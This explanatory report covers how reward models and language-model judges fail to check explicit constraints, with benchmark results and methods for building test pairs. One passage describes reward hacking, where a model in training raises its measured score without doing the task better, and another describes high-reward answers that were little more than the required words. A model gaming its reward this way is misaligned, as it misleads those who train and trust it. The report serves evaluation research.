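# How reward models and language-model judges fail to enforce explicit instructions, and how to test for it

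## What reward models and judges do, and what counts as ignoring a constraint

Reward models and LLM judges are language models that grade the answers of other language models. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude.) A *reward model* gives an answer a single numerical score, and developers train it on records of which answers people preferred. An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose model that someone prompts, in ordinary words, to score, compare or check answers. Developers use both because human grading is slow and expensive, and a training run can produce far more answers than any team could read.

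Reward models and language-model judges both have trouble checking whether an answer follows a plain instruction. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 160 prompts, each with a precise demand, such as answering without the letter u. Each prompt came with four answers, only one of which complied, so guessing would score 25%. The highest score among the leading models was 66.3%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 41.9%. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so these figures show that the problem was real in 2025 but are little guide to its size today.

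### Two examples

This report uses two invented examples throughout. In the *sorting example*, a user asks for the list 4, 2, 4, 1 in ascending order with duplicates kept. One answer is just "1, 2, 4, 4". The other has a heading, a tidy layout and a sentence on how sorting works, but it gives the list as 1, 2, 4, leaving out the second 4 that the user asked to keep.

In the *single-question example*, a user wants one question to open a book-club discussion. One answer gives one question, and the other gives three, with commentary on what each might bring out. At a glance, the answer that violates the instruction looks better in both cases.

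### How a reward model learns

Reward model training starts from comparisons between answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes how contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. In each pair, the higher-ranked answer is the "chosen" one and the other is the "rejected" one.

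The reward model itself begins as a copy of a language model. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, describe a common construction: developers take off the final layers, which produce words, and put in a linear layer that outputs one number. To connect those numbers to preferences, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is then

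$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

In the sorting example, suppose a reward model scores the compliant answer 1.2 and the polished violating answer 2.0. The violating answer's chance of being preferred is then e^2.0 / (e^1.2 + e^2.0) ≈ 7.39 / (3.32 + 7.39), or about 69%.

Only the gap between the scores matters in this formula. Adding ten to both would leave the 69% untouched, so a score of 2.0 means nothing on its own. (OpenAI shifted its scores so that answers written by its own contractors averaged zero.)

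Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, which for one pair is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)$$

If the contractor chose "1, 2, 4, 4", the scores above give a loss of about 1.17, and training raises the compliant answer's score relative to the other's. If the contractor chose the polished list, the loss is only 0.37, and training widens the existing gap. The formula doesn't refer to duplicates or to anything else the instruction demands. A reward model learns to give higher scores for meeting those demands only as far as the people who ranked the answers favored it, and only if the data contained pairs where meeting them made a difference.

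People also disagree a good deal. OpenAI's training contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When OpenAI evaluated its finished models, it asked contractors for an overall quality rating from 1 to 7 and a separate yes or no on whether the answer satisfied the constraint in the instruction. Rankings combine these two judgments, so a reward model trained on them gets no separate label for whether the constraint was satisfied.

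### How people prompt a judge

An LLM judge needs no special training. Its prompt contains the user's request, one or more answers, and directions for grading. In typical templates from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a judge scoring one answer reasons step by step and then gives an integer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In a *pairwise comparison*, it receives two answers and picks the better one based on helpfulness, accuracy and depth of explanation. Some prompts also supply a reference answer. In a template from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the judge must compare the answer with the reference and correct any mistakes before giving a rating.

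Neither template in the *Guide* mentions the explicit terms of the request. In the single-question example, a judge would be following its prompt if it rewarded three annotated questions for depth of explanation.

The format matters as well as the wording. Malik and colleagues asked judges to pick the best of four answers, and also to rate each answer separately from 1 to 10. In the separate ratings, judges often gave several of the four answers the same score, so the researchers had to award partial credit for ties. A 1-to-10 scale can be too coarse to register a difference as small as a missing 4.

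An *overall judgment* is a score or preference for the whole answer, like all of those above. A *checklist* instead lists the separate constraints in the instruction, and the judge answers yes or no to each. For the sorting example, the checklist might be "Are the numbers in ascending order?" and "Do both 4s appear?" The approach scales reasonably well. InFoBench, an earlier benchmark cited in *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), breaks 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no requirements.

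### Where the verdicts go

Some leaderboards rank models by a judge's verdicts. In one experiment, *Chatbot Arena* (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo to compare each model's answers to 350 prompts with answers from the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. The judge compared every pair twice, once in each order, because the position of an answer can affect the verdict. A win earned ten points, a tie five and a loss none, and a decisive result counted three times. If such a judge favors tidy lists with missing numbers, models that drop duplicates will rank higher.

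Other verdicts determine which answer a user receives. In *best-of-N*, a system generates N answers, a reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest scorer, without changing the generating model. (Malik and colleagues used N = 16.) If the system had only the two sorting answers to choose from, it would deliver "1, 2, 4" every time, not just 69% of the time as the figure above might suggest, because 2.0 is larger than 1.2. A gap of 0.01 would have the same effect.

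The third use is reinforcement learning. A model in training answers a prompt, the grader scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI's version also subtracted a penalty from the score when the model diverged from its starting point, to limit over-optimization of the reward model. The grader's mistakes affect what the model learns and can lead to *reward hacking*, in which the model raises its measured reward without doing better at the intended task.

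### Constraints, and the programs that check them

An *explicit constraint* is an output requirement stated in the instruction, such as a count, a format, or something to include or leave out. OpenAI's paper gives the example "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less." Unstated preferences don't count, even if they are easy to guess. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) defines an instruction as a task description plus a set of constraints, all of which an answer must satisfy to follow the instruction.

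*VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses the common division of constraints into hard and soft. A *hard constraint*, such as length, can be checked by a program, called a *verifier*. Checking a *soft constraint* requires interpreting the answer's meaning or style.

Program-checked instructions became a standard test with IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues at Google introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). They wanted to avoid human graders, who are expensive and hard to reproduce, and model graders, whose accuracy depends on the grading model. So they chose 25 types of instruction that a simple program can check, including word counts, required keywords, a ban on commas and output in JSON (a structured data format), and wrote 541 prompts that each contain one or more of them. In November 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the individual instructions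 but followed every instruction in only 76.9% of the prompts. Those scores are now out of date, but the gap between them still matters because a model that usually follows each instruction will fail more often when it must follow several at once.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Zhou and colleagues describe an email that had to end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model puts that sentence in bold, the added asterisks cause an exact string match to reject a correct answer. They therefore added a loose check, which retests the answer with every combination of formatting marks, first line and last line removed. The loose check wrongly passes some answers, such as when removing the first line brings an overlong text under its word limit, so they report results from both checks.

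Verifiers for the running examples can fail in similar ways. A verifier for the sorting example should compare the output with the exact sequence 1, 2, 4, 4. If it compares them as sets, it will pass "1, 2, 4", because sets ignore repeats. For the single-question example, counting question marks mostly works, but it would pass "What did you like, and would you read it again?", which contains two questions but only one question mark.

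The line between hard and soft constraints depends partly on how much code someone has written to check them. Peng and colleagues treat only length, format and keywords as hard and send everything else to an LLM judge. Under that rule, a demand to answer in German would go to the judge, whereas Zhou and colleagues and Goldstein and colleagues both check language with a program. The choice matters because a judge is much less reliable on such questions than a well-written verifier. When Goldstein and colleagues compared their judge, the 2026 model Gemma-4-31b, with human annotators, it reached an F1 score of 0.73, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses.

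### Three ways to get it wrong

Suppose a judge prefers "1, 2, 4" to "1, 2, 4, 4". Something has failed, but the verdict alone does not reveal what.

The judge or reward model may not have noticed the constraint, in the sense that its verdict would be the same if the user had never mentioned duplicates. It then grades both answers as replies to "sort these numbers". Lambert and colleagues report that reward models have trouble with pairs in which the rejected answer looks good but responds to a different prompt. Failing to notice part of the prompt would explain this, though a score alone cannot prove that it is the cause.

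Or the judge may have noticed the constraint but checked it wrongly. In that case, its explanation mentions duplicates but states that "1, 2, 4" keeps them. Peng and colleagues found what looks like this error when they tested pairs in which the rejected answer broke only hard constraints. The reasoning model QwQ-32B, judging without help, was right on 31.5% of the pairs, while automatically generated code was right on 60.6%. (Random guessing would be right on about half, so ties probably counted as misses.) The model did particularly badly on keywords and length, which Peng and colleagues suggest may be because language models count poorly. If it generally overlooked constraints, there would be no obvious reason for it to do worse on those two types. QwQ-32B is now an old model, and a current one may well count better.

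Finally, the judge may detect the violation but let other qualities outweigh it. It detects that a 4 is missing and still prefers the answer with the heading and the explanation. Length can have the same effect through *length bias*, a preference for longer answers beyond what their content justifies. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) advises judges that polish and apparent completeness do not excuse a violation, and that a single violation can disqualify an answer if a compliant alternative exists. In its example, a prompt requests 20 musical groups from the 2000s in random order, and a list that includes groups from the 2010s should lose to one that does not.

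The distinction matters because each failure needs a different fix. Repeating the constraint in the judge's prompt might help if the judge overlooked it, but would do little if the judge cannot count. Failures are harder to diagnose in reward models than in judges because reward models output only scores, without reasons.

### When a violation may be forgiven

It is sometimes right to prefer the answer that violates the constraint. If the only compliant answer in the single-question example were "Thoughts?", it would be no use to a book club, and most users would rather have three good questions and cross out two.

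Goldstein and colleagues build this into their definition of instruction following, which requires an answer to satisfy the explicit constraints while still performing the task. They did so because, when they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on an existing dataset whose constraints don't take the main task into account, some answers that earned high rewards contained little except the words the constraint required.

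Malik and colleagues faced the same difficulty. They thought it was unclear in advance whether a poor answer that satisfies a constraint is better than a good answer that misses it. They avoided the question by taking all four answers to a prompt from the same model, which keeps quality roughly level. They also dropped constraints that tend to ruin any answer, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

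A scoring rule determines how much one missed constraint matters, whether or not its designers discuss it. *Replay Failures as Successes* uses an all-or-nothing definition, so an answer that meets nine of ten constraints fails. Goldstein and colleagues use a weighted sum, so the same answer loses only the missed constraint's share of the score. All-or-nothing scoring suits the sorting example, because a list with a missing entry is wrong data. The weighted sum seems fairer for a long document in which one table is missing a row.

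A workable rule, close to the one in *Beyond Rubrics*, is that an answer that follows the constraint and does the job should beat one that violates the constraint. A judge should weigh compliance against other qualities only when no answer does both. In the two running examples, "1, 2, 4, 4" and the single good question each give the user everything they asked for, so under this rule a judge that prefers the alternatives is wrong.

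## Building answer pairs that test a single constraint

The two running examples make poor tests as they stand because the answers in each differ in length and commentary as well as in compliance. A better test item uses answers that differ, as far as possible, only in whether they satisfy the constraint.

### How to build an item

The constraint should be one whose violation a reader could point to, such as "keep duplicates", rather than one like "be concise", where two careful readers could disagree about whether an answer complies. It should also fit the task. When Malik and colleagues attached constraints to user prompts for RewardBench 2, they had to throw out nonsensical combinations, such as a rule about naming variables in a request that had nothing to do with code.

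The next step is to write a compliant answer and a second version that breaks the constraint but is otherwise identical. The table shows such a pair for each running example, along with a second instruction that reverses which answer is correct.

| Instruction | Answer A | Answer B | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 4, 2, 4, 1 in ascending order and keep duplicates. | 1, 2, 4, 4 | 1, 2, 4 | A |
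| Sort 4, 2, 4, 1 in ascending order and remove duplicates. | 1, 2, 4, 4 | 1, 2, 4 | B |
| Give me one question to open a book-club discussion. | Which character did you trust at first, only to change your mind by the end? | Which character did you trust? When did that change? Would you read the book again? | A |
| Give me three questions to open a book-club discussion. | Which character did you trust at first, only to change your mind by the end? | Which character did you trust? When did that change? Would you read the book again? | B |

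The book-club answers have 15 words each, so length gives neither an advantage. The sorting answers can't be exactly the same length, because dropping a number shortens the list, but the difference would be tiny in a list of fifty numbers.

Reversing the instruction helps catch a judge whose preference for some other feature happens to match the constraint. A judge that always favors the longer list will get "keep duplicates" right and "remove duplicates" wrong. A judge can consistently get both right only if its verdict depends on the constraint.

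A verifier can label the sorting items, but the book-club items need a person to count the questions. When a label depends on reading, two people should judge the item separately, and the builder should drop it if they disagree.

Finally, an LLM judge should evaluate each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. A judge that always picks the first answer would score 100% if the compliant answer always came first and 0% if it always came second. Over both orders it scores 50%, the same as random guessing. Reward models don't need this step because they score each answer on its own.

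Edited violations may not resemble the mistakes models make on their own. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) criticize earlier benchmarks for using forced errors, which they consider unrepresentative of what a reward model encounters in training. Malik and colleagues have some evidence for this from their factuality questions. Reward models found wrong answers harder to spot when the errors had arisen naturally than when a prompt had told the generating model to insert them.

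The type of edit also affects how well a judge scores. *FormalRewardBench* (2026), a test from a different field, formal mathematical proof, includes several kinds of deliberate error. It reports that Claude Opus 4.5, grading one proof at a time, was right on 52% of the items with minimal variations and 78% of those with injected Python code. A test of instruction following that is full of crude violations would similarly overstate a judge's ability.

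The alternative to editing is to sample many answers to one prompt and use a verifier to sort them into compliant and violating. All the answers should come from the same model. This keeps their quality similar and avoids a bias that Malik and colleagues found, in which reward models slightly favor text from the language model they were initialized from. Sampled answers will still differ in wording, facts and length. Edited pairs are therefore better for testing whether a judge can detect a violation at all, while sampled pairs are better for estimating how often it will miss one in use.

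### LLMBar

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced LLMBar, an early benchmark for this problem, in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. They wanted pairs in which one answer was objectively better, because the labels in existing preference data often reflected personal taste. For example, they discarded an item that asked for a single question with a yes-or-no answer. The original dataset labeled "Did you have lunch today?" as better than "Did you attend the meeting?", although both follow the instruction.

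LLMBar contains 419 pairs, each with one answer that follows the instruction and one that doesn't. The *natural* set of 100 pairs comes from existing preference data, which the researchers checked and often rewrote. The other 319 pairs form the *adversarial* set, in which the wrong answer tends to look better. It has four subsets:

| Subset | Pairs | Where the wrong answer comes from | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-4 with added rules |
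|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 134 | A stronger writer's answer to a similar instruction | 64.2% | 78.7% |
| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's answer to GPT-4's variation on the instruction | 76.6% | 86.4% |
| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4's attempt at a plausible but unhelpful answer | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| Manual | 46 | The researchers themselves | 75.0% | 80.4% |

For Neighbor, the researchers searched the same dataset for the most similar instruction that still fell below a similarity threshold. A weak model, LLaMA-7B, answered the original instruction, and the wrong answer was the dataset's own reply to the neighboring one, by a person or a stronger model. In one item the user wants the surface area of a cube with side length 4. The right answer is just "96", and the wrong one is a fluent explanation of the general formula. (LLaMA-7B had said 144, so the researchers corrected it by hand.)

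GPTInst works the same way, except that GPT-4 writes the neighboring instruction. In one item, GPT-4 changed a question about the phrase "smaller fish to fry" to one about "bigger fish to fry", and ChatGPT's good explanation of "bigger fish to fry" became the wrong answer to the original question. For GPTOut, the researchers asked GPT-4 for answers that only seemed helpful. GPT-4 usually wrote something either correct or obviously wrong instead, which may be why the subset is small. The researchers also warn that GPT-4 may have an unfair advantage when it judges its own errors. The Manual items follow similar patterns. In one, the question is what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The correct answer is "There was an independence referendum", and the wrong answer is a paragraph of background that never mentions the vote.

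Most of these pairs test whether an answer responds to the right request, which is broader than testing one explicit constraint. The labels seem sound, though. Zeng and colleagues gave 80 pairs to two of their own team members who had not built the set, and the two agreed on 94% of them. The equivalent figure for MT-Bench, an earlier benchmark, was 63%. The two LLMBar readers knew what the benchmark was for, so ordinary users might agree less often.

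GPT-4 was right on 93.5% of the natural pairs but only 73.1% of the adversarial ones, with each subset weighted equally. Its adversarial score rose to 80.8% when the researchers added three rules to the prompt. The judge had to consider whether an answer carried out the instruction before considering its helpfulness, accuracy and detail. It also had to treat an answer containing more or less than the instruction asked for as a failure to execute it precisely, and to ignore the order of the answers.

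The rule about giving more or less than asked describes the error in the single-question example almost exactly. It may have contributed to the gains, but the experiment didn't test the rules separately. The biggest gain was on Neighbor, where the wrong answer replies to a different instruction, while the result on GPTOut barely changed. So the rules mostly helped GPT-4 reject answers to the wrong request, and did little to help it reject bad answers to the right one.

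Other additions helped less. With the rules in place, GPT-4 reached 82.8% when it also wrote its own reference answer and up to three questions about what the instruction required. Asking it to explain its reasoning before deciding lowered the score to 76.6%, and Zeng and colleagues observed that the explanations often favored the better-looking answer. That result comes from a 2023 model and may not hold for current models, many of which are trained to reason step by step.

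### What the two orders reveal

Zeng and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and reported two figures: accuracy averaged over the orders, and the share of pairs on which the judge chose the same answer both times. Together these give a third figure that is more useful than either. When a judge changes its choice after the swap, it is right once and wrong once, so the pair contributes half a point to average accuracy. Writing A for accuracy and G for agreement, the share of pairs it gets right in both orders is

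$$A - \frac{1 - G}{2}$$

On the adversarial set, GPT-4 without the rules had an accuracy of 73.1% and chose the same answer in both orders on 89.0% of the pairs. It was therefore right in both orders on about 67.6% of the pairs and wrong in both on 21.4%. Most of the improvement with the rules came from correcting pairs it had got wrong in both orders, whose share fell to 14.7%, while the share of inconsistent judgments only fell from 11% to 9%.

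Weaker judges could be far less consistent. When Falcon-180B-Chat had to explain its reasoning first, it chose the same answer in both orders for just 12% of pairs. Random guessing would give 50% agreement, so Falcon was mostly choosing by position, even though its accuracy of 51.7% looks like guessing.

A judge can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate, so consistency alone is weak evidence that a judge is good. Zeng and colleagues showed GPT-4 its two conflicting explanations and asked for a final decision. Agreement on the adversarial set rose from 91.0% with the rules alone to 96.0%, but accuracy fell from 80.8% to 80.1%.

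Some recent tests, including the one in *RM-OPD* (2026), randomize which answer comes first instead of running both orders. This takes half as many judge calls, and over a large test it balances out a preference for one position. Running both orders is worth the extra calls when the test has only a few dozen items or when the goal is to find out which verdicts are unstable.

### The objection to filtering

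The researchers behind LLMBar filtered its adversarial items in a way that makes every score on them harder to interpret. Four judges based on ChatGPT compared each candidate pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They then checked and edited the remaining pairs.

This filtering selects for ChatGPT's mistakes. ChatGPT scored 32.0% on the adversarial set, well below the 50% expected from guessing, but that score doesn't show how often ChatGPT errs in general, because the filter had removed most of the pairs it handled well. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the set harder for ChatGPT.

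For other judges, the effect depends on how many of ChatGPT's errors they share. Suppose the filtering judge gets 20 of 100 candidates wrong, and only those 20 are kept. A second judge gets 10 of the original 100 wrong. If all 10 of those errors are among the 20 kept, it scores 50% on the filtered set. If its errors are unrelated to the first judge's, only about 2 are among the 20, and the same judge scores about 90%.

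Some evidence suggests that the wrong answers also mislead models other than ChatGPT. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, which had no part in the filtering, scored 32.6%. A reward model trained on human preferences scored 38.0% on the adversarial set, compared with 70.0% on the natural set. These models probably shared a real preference for polish over compliance, though the filter would have favored items that exposed it. Scores on the unfiltered candidates would help separate the two effects, but Zeng and colleagues don't report them.

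A filtered set helps find weaknesses but gives a poor estimate of how common they are. Anyone building one should keep the unfiltered candidates, report scores on both sets, and filter with judges that are not being tested.

### Fitting constraints to existing answers

An appendix to LLMBar tests explicit constraints more directly. Zeng and colleagues took existing pairs, each with a plain answer from LLaMA-7B and a better-looking one from the source dataset, and used a program to find a constraint that only the plain answer satisfied, such as a response of exactly 23 words or one without the character "f". They then added the constraint to the instruction, calling it the first priority and stating that the answer could sacrifice quality to meet it. The compliant answer should therefore win even if it is otherwise worse.

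This produced 89 pairs across nine types of constraint. GPT-4, with the three rules in its prompt, was right 46.6% of the time. Its verdicts in the two orders agreed on 76.4% of pairs, so by the formula above it was right in both orders on 31 pairs, wrong in both on 37, and inconsistent on 21. Adding its own reference answer and questions raised its score to 55.6%. The sampling error on 89 pairs is about 10 points either way, so neither score is clearly different from guessing.

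The other models did worse with the same rules. PaLM 2 scored 19.1% and ChatGPT 28.1%, so far below 50% that they must have been systematically choosing the better-looking answer. Filtering can't explain this, because Zeng and colleagues describe no ChatGPT filter for this subset. But the pairs aren't closely matched, because one answer comes from a stronger writer. A judge could fail by overlooking the constraint, miscounting, or letting quality outweigh the constraint.

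Their *negation* test controls for the answers much better. For each instruction they took a helpful answer and an unhelpful one, then added a prefix asking for an unhelpful response, which makes the unhelpful answer correct. The same two answers therefore appear under opposite instructions, as in the table of running examples. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat was right 99.2% of the time without the prefix and 5.9% with it. In other words, it nearly always chose the helpful answer and the prefix made almost no difference. GPT-4 scored 100% and 97.5%. (ChatGPT helped to filter these items as well, so its own score of 20.3% is less informative.)

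A similar test used arithmetic. Each pair contained a correct sum in base 9 and a correct sum in base 10, and the instruction specified the base. GPT-4 chose correctly on 63.9% of the base-10 items but only 21.3% of the base-9 ones. A judge that has no trouble with the request for an unhelpful answer can evidently still fail on another unusual requirement.

All these models are now obsolete, and their scores are only of historical interest. Swapping the instruction while keeping the answers fixed is still one of the easiest ways to show that a judge is ignoring part of a prompt.

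### Precise instruction following in RewardBench 2

The Precise Instruction Following subset of RewardBench 2 (2025) is more recent and tests only explicit constraints. Malik and colleagues built its 160 items by taking prompts from real chatbot conversations and adding to each a constraint from IFBench, a collection of instructions that programs can check. They generated answers with five strong models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then used verifiers to select one compliant and three violating answers for each item, and read every item to make sure that following the constraint hadn't spoiled the compliant answer.

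In one item, the user asks for the root meaning of "politics" with an emoji at the end of every sentence. One violating answer ends with three emojis in a row. A judge that only checks whether the answer contains emojis would accept it, so the item tests whether the judge checks every sentence.

The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored highest, at 66.3%. Only three of the 21 models in the paper's main table scored below 40%, which doesn't match the introduction's claim that leading models fall below that level.

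The same reward model, the best of 2025, scored 98.4% on staying on topic. Malik and colleagues built that subset with a method from LLMBar, altering the prompt slightly and using replies to the altered version as wrong answers. The model almost always rejected these replies, the kind of error ChatGPT failed to catch in 2023, but it still chose a violating answer on a third of the explicit constraints. A high relevance score therefore doesn't show that a model enforces explicit constraints, which have to be tested directly.

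More capable models do not always score higher on constraints either. Claude Opus 4 scored 41.9%, below the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 54.4%. Malik and colleagues also trained reward models of different sizes on the same preference data. Those based on Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 44.4% with 8 billion parameters and 41.9% with 70 billion. The larger model had no visible advantage on constraints, though it did better on the benchmark as a whole.

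Small gaps in these scores mean little, because 160 items is not many. For the best score, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.663 \times 0.337}{160}} \approx 0.073$$

or about 7 points either way. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 61.9% is only about seven items behind the leader, and a fresh set of prompts could easily reverse the two. The gap between the leader and Claude Opus 4 is about 39 items, which is too large to put down to chance. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take roughly 950 items.

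You can compare two judges more precisely by looking at the items on which they differ, since both were given the same prompts. This requires verdicts for each item, which a Stanford database publishes for 188 entrants on 1,824 items from the benchmark by Malik and colleagues.

Chance level also depends on how the judge sees the four answers. *RM-OPD* splits each four-answer item into three pairwise comparisons and counts it as correct only if the judge wins all three, in a test limited to the benchmark's math and safety items. Flipping a coin for each comparison would then succeed only 12.5% of the time, against 25% for picking one of four at random. Scores from the two formats shouldn't appear side by side without a note, and neither should be set against accuracy on ordinary pairs, where chance is 50%. (Asking for a full ranking of several answers, as Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in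 *IF-RewardBench*, do, is a different test again.)

Later scores are scarce, but *Beyond Rubrics* gives some from June 2026 for a method that writes a reusable judging guide for each subject area. On Precise Instruction Following, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 45.0% without a guide, no better than many models from the year before, and 76.1% with one. The older and smaller Qwen3-8B rose from 30.0% to 42.8% with a guide.

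The improvement for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is big enough to take seriously, but the test was small. The researchers used 100 of the 160 items to develop the guide, which left about 60 for testing, so each score has a margin of error of 11 to 13 points. They averaged three runs, which evens out variation in the judge's replies but doesn't add prompts. The test items also came from the same subset as the 100 used for the guide, so it might help less with constraints unlike those. DeepSeek-V4-Flash isn't among the strongest models of 2026, and no one seems to have published comparable scores for those that are.

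### What verifier-made labels leave out

Frick and colleagues use verifiers on a larger scale in Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that reuses the prompts and checking programs from IFEval. Four models each produced 32 answers per prompt. The researchers dropped prompts that the models answered correctly nearly always or almost never, then drew five pairs from each remaining set of answers, with one passing and one failing answer in random order. The models made these errors without being asked to, and the researchers had objected to edited answers because their errors do not arise this way.

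The best reward model in the 2024 results was right on 64% of the IFEval pairs, where guessing gives 50%. Claude 3.5 scored 58% with the better of two judging prompts, but 86% on math with the same prompt. A baseline that used only length scored 52%, so a judge with a strong length bias would have gained almost nothing from it. These judges are all out of date, but newer ones won't remove a limitation of the design. An IFEval prompt can contain several instructions, and a failing answer may have broken any of them, so the pair doesn't show which constraint the judge missed.

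A verifier's label also covers only the property the program checks. Frick and colleagues assume that experts would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one, which is reasonable for math, where a wrong result is useless, but less safe for instructions. There, a judge would lose a point for preferring three good questions to a bare "Thoughts?". This is why the manual check in RewardBench 2 matters. A builder who can't read every item should at least read a sample of those the judge gets wrong, since some of the labels may be wrong instead.

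The larger omission is soft constraints, such as a request for a warm tone or for an explanation a ten-year-old would understand. Programs can't reliably check whether an answer meets them, so tests built entirely on verifiers leave them out. Developers most need a judge for these constraints, because for a hard constraint they could run the verifier itself. A good score on word counts and emojis shows that a judge takes account of explicit demands, but it is only indirect evidence of how the judge handles tone. To test tone directly, people have to write or choose the pairs and agree on the labels, as Zeng and colleagues did. This is slow, which explains why most of the available numbers concern things a program can count.

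## Testing whether a judge can check constraints one at a time

A tester can give the judge an instruction, one answer and a checklist, ask for a verdict on each item, and compare each verdict with a reference label, ideally from a person. This test is more direct than a pairwise comparison, which can't show which of several constraints a judge missed. For the answer "1, 2, 4" in the sorting example, the right verdicts are yes to "Are the numbers in ascending order?" and no to "Do both 4s appear?"

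*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this kind, built from 141 instructions with 653 constraints in total. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote the answers, because a stronger one would have left few violations to detect. People then labeled whether the answer met each constraint (yes, partial or no). Three annotators labeled the same tenth of the instructions and agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

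One instruction asks for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". The answer is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." The checklist asks whether there are exactly two sentences, whether the text avoids "e", and whether the grammar is correct. The labels are yes, no and yes, because the second sentence contains four e's. A judge giving an overall judgment could pass this answer because it reads well, but a judge using the checklist has to decide separately whether the text avoids "e".

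The meaning of "yes" depends on how the items are worded. In MCJudgeBench it always means that the answer satisfies the constraint, but some checklists also contain items that describe faults. Under a judging prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the judge must mark such an item true if the fault is present. A tester with both kinds of item has to reverse the labels on one kind before calculating any score.

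### Why plain accuracy misleads

MCJudgeBench has 653 labels, of which 555 are "yes", 65 are "no" and 33 are "partial". A program that always answered "yes" would therefore be right 85.0% of the time. Only three of the 11 judge configurations that Lee and colleagues tested did better. The most accurate, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 85.8%, which is only five more correct verdicts than the program. GPT-5.2 scored 77.5% when set to answer without reasoning first.

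The judges are still more useful than the program, which would never find a violation. Accuracy doesn't show this because most constraints are satisfied. Two other measures give satisfied and unsatisfied constraints equal weight. For simplicity, we can count both "partial" and "no" as unsatisfied, which gives 98 unsatisfied constraints. A hypothetical judge might pass 480 of the 555 satisfied constraints and reject 70 of the unsatisfied ones.

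*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the judge's accuracy on the two groups:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{480}{555} + \frac{70}{98}\right) \approx 79.0\%$$

The always-yes program gets 100% on one group and 0% on the other, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin flip.

*Macro-F1* also takes account of false alarms. It starts with a separate F1 score for each group,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

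where TP is the number of constraints the judge correctly put in the group, FP the number it wrongly put there, and FN the number it wrongly left out. For the unsatisfied group these are 70, 75 and 28, which gives 140/243, or 0.58. For the satisfied group the score is 960/1,063, or 0.90. Macro-F1 is the average of the two.

| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 (two groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
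| Always-yes program | 85.0% | 50.0% | 0.46 |
| Imagined judge | 84.2% | 79.0% | 0.74 |

Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on how many constraints are in each group, so it suits comparisons between tests with different shares of violations. For the same reason, it can't show how often the judge's complaints are correct. The imagined judge reports 145 unsatisfied constraints, and more than half of those reports (75) are false alarms. The low F1 score for the unsatisfied group reflects this.

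Lee and colleagues report macro-F1 over all three labels, on which the always-yes program would score 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, at 0.637. GPT-5.2 without reasoning scored 0.592, nearly the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.598, although their accuracies differed by eight points. The choice of measure matters even more for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without reasoning, which came second on accuracy and second from last on macro-F1.

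GPT-5.2's accuracy is low partly because it judges too strictly. Without reasoning, it made about 147 errors, but only 98 constraints were unsatisfied, so at least 49 of the errors were satisfied constraints that it marked "partial" or "no".

These figures are not very precise. If a judge catches 70% of the 65 clear violations, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points either way. The easiest of the benchmark's three parts contains only six clear violations. Someone building a similar test should include many more violated constraints than ordinary answers contain, and compare judges by balanced accuracy.

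### Partly satisfied constraints

Most judges in MCJudgeBench were more likely to mark a constraint "yes" than "partial" when an answer satisfied it only in part, as when a timeline must date every event but omits the date for one of twenty events. The benchmark has only 33 partial labels, so the exact rates are uncertain, but newer judges make the same error.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), from a team that overlaps with VerIF's, introduced RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 human-labeled checklist items for long research reports and the step-by-step records of coding agents, rather than short chat answers. The researchers read through leading models' mistakes and found that judges sometimes treated fragments of evidence as full compliance and sometimes added requirements that weren't in the checklist, such as a particular wording.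 On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as compulsory.

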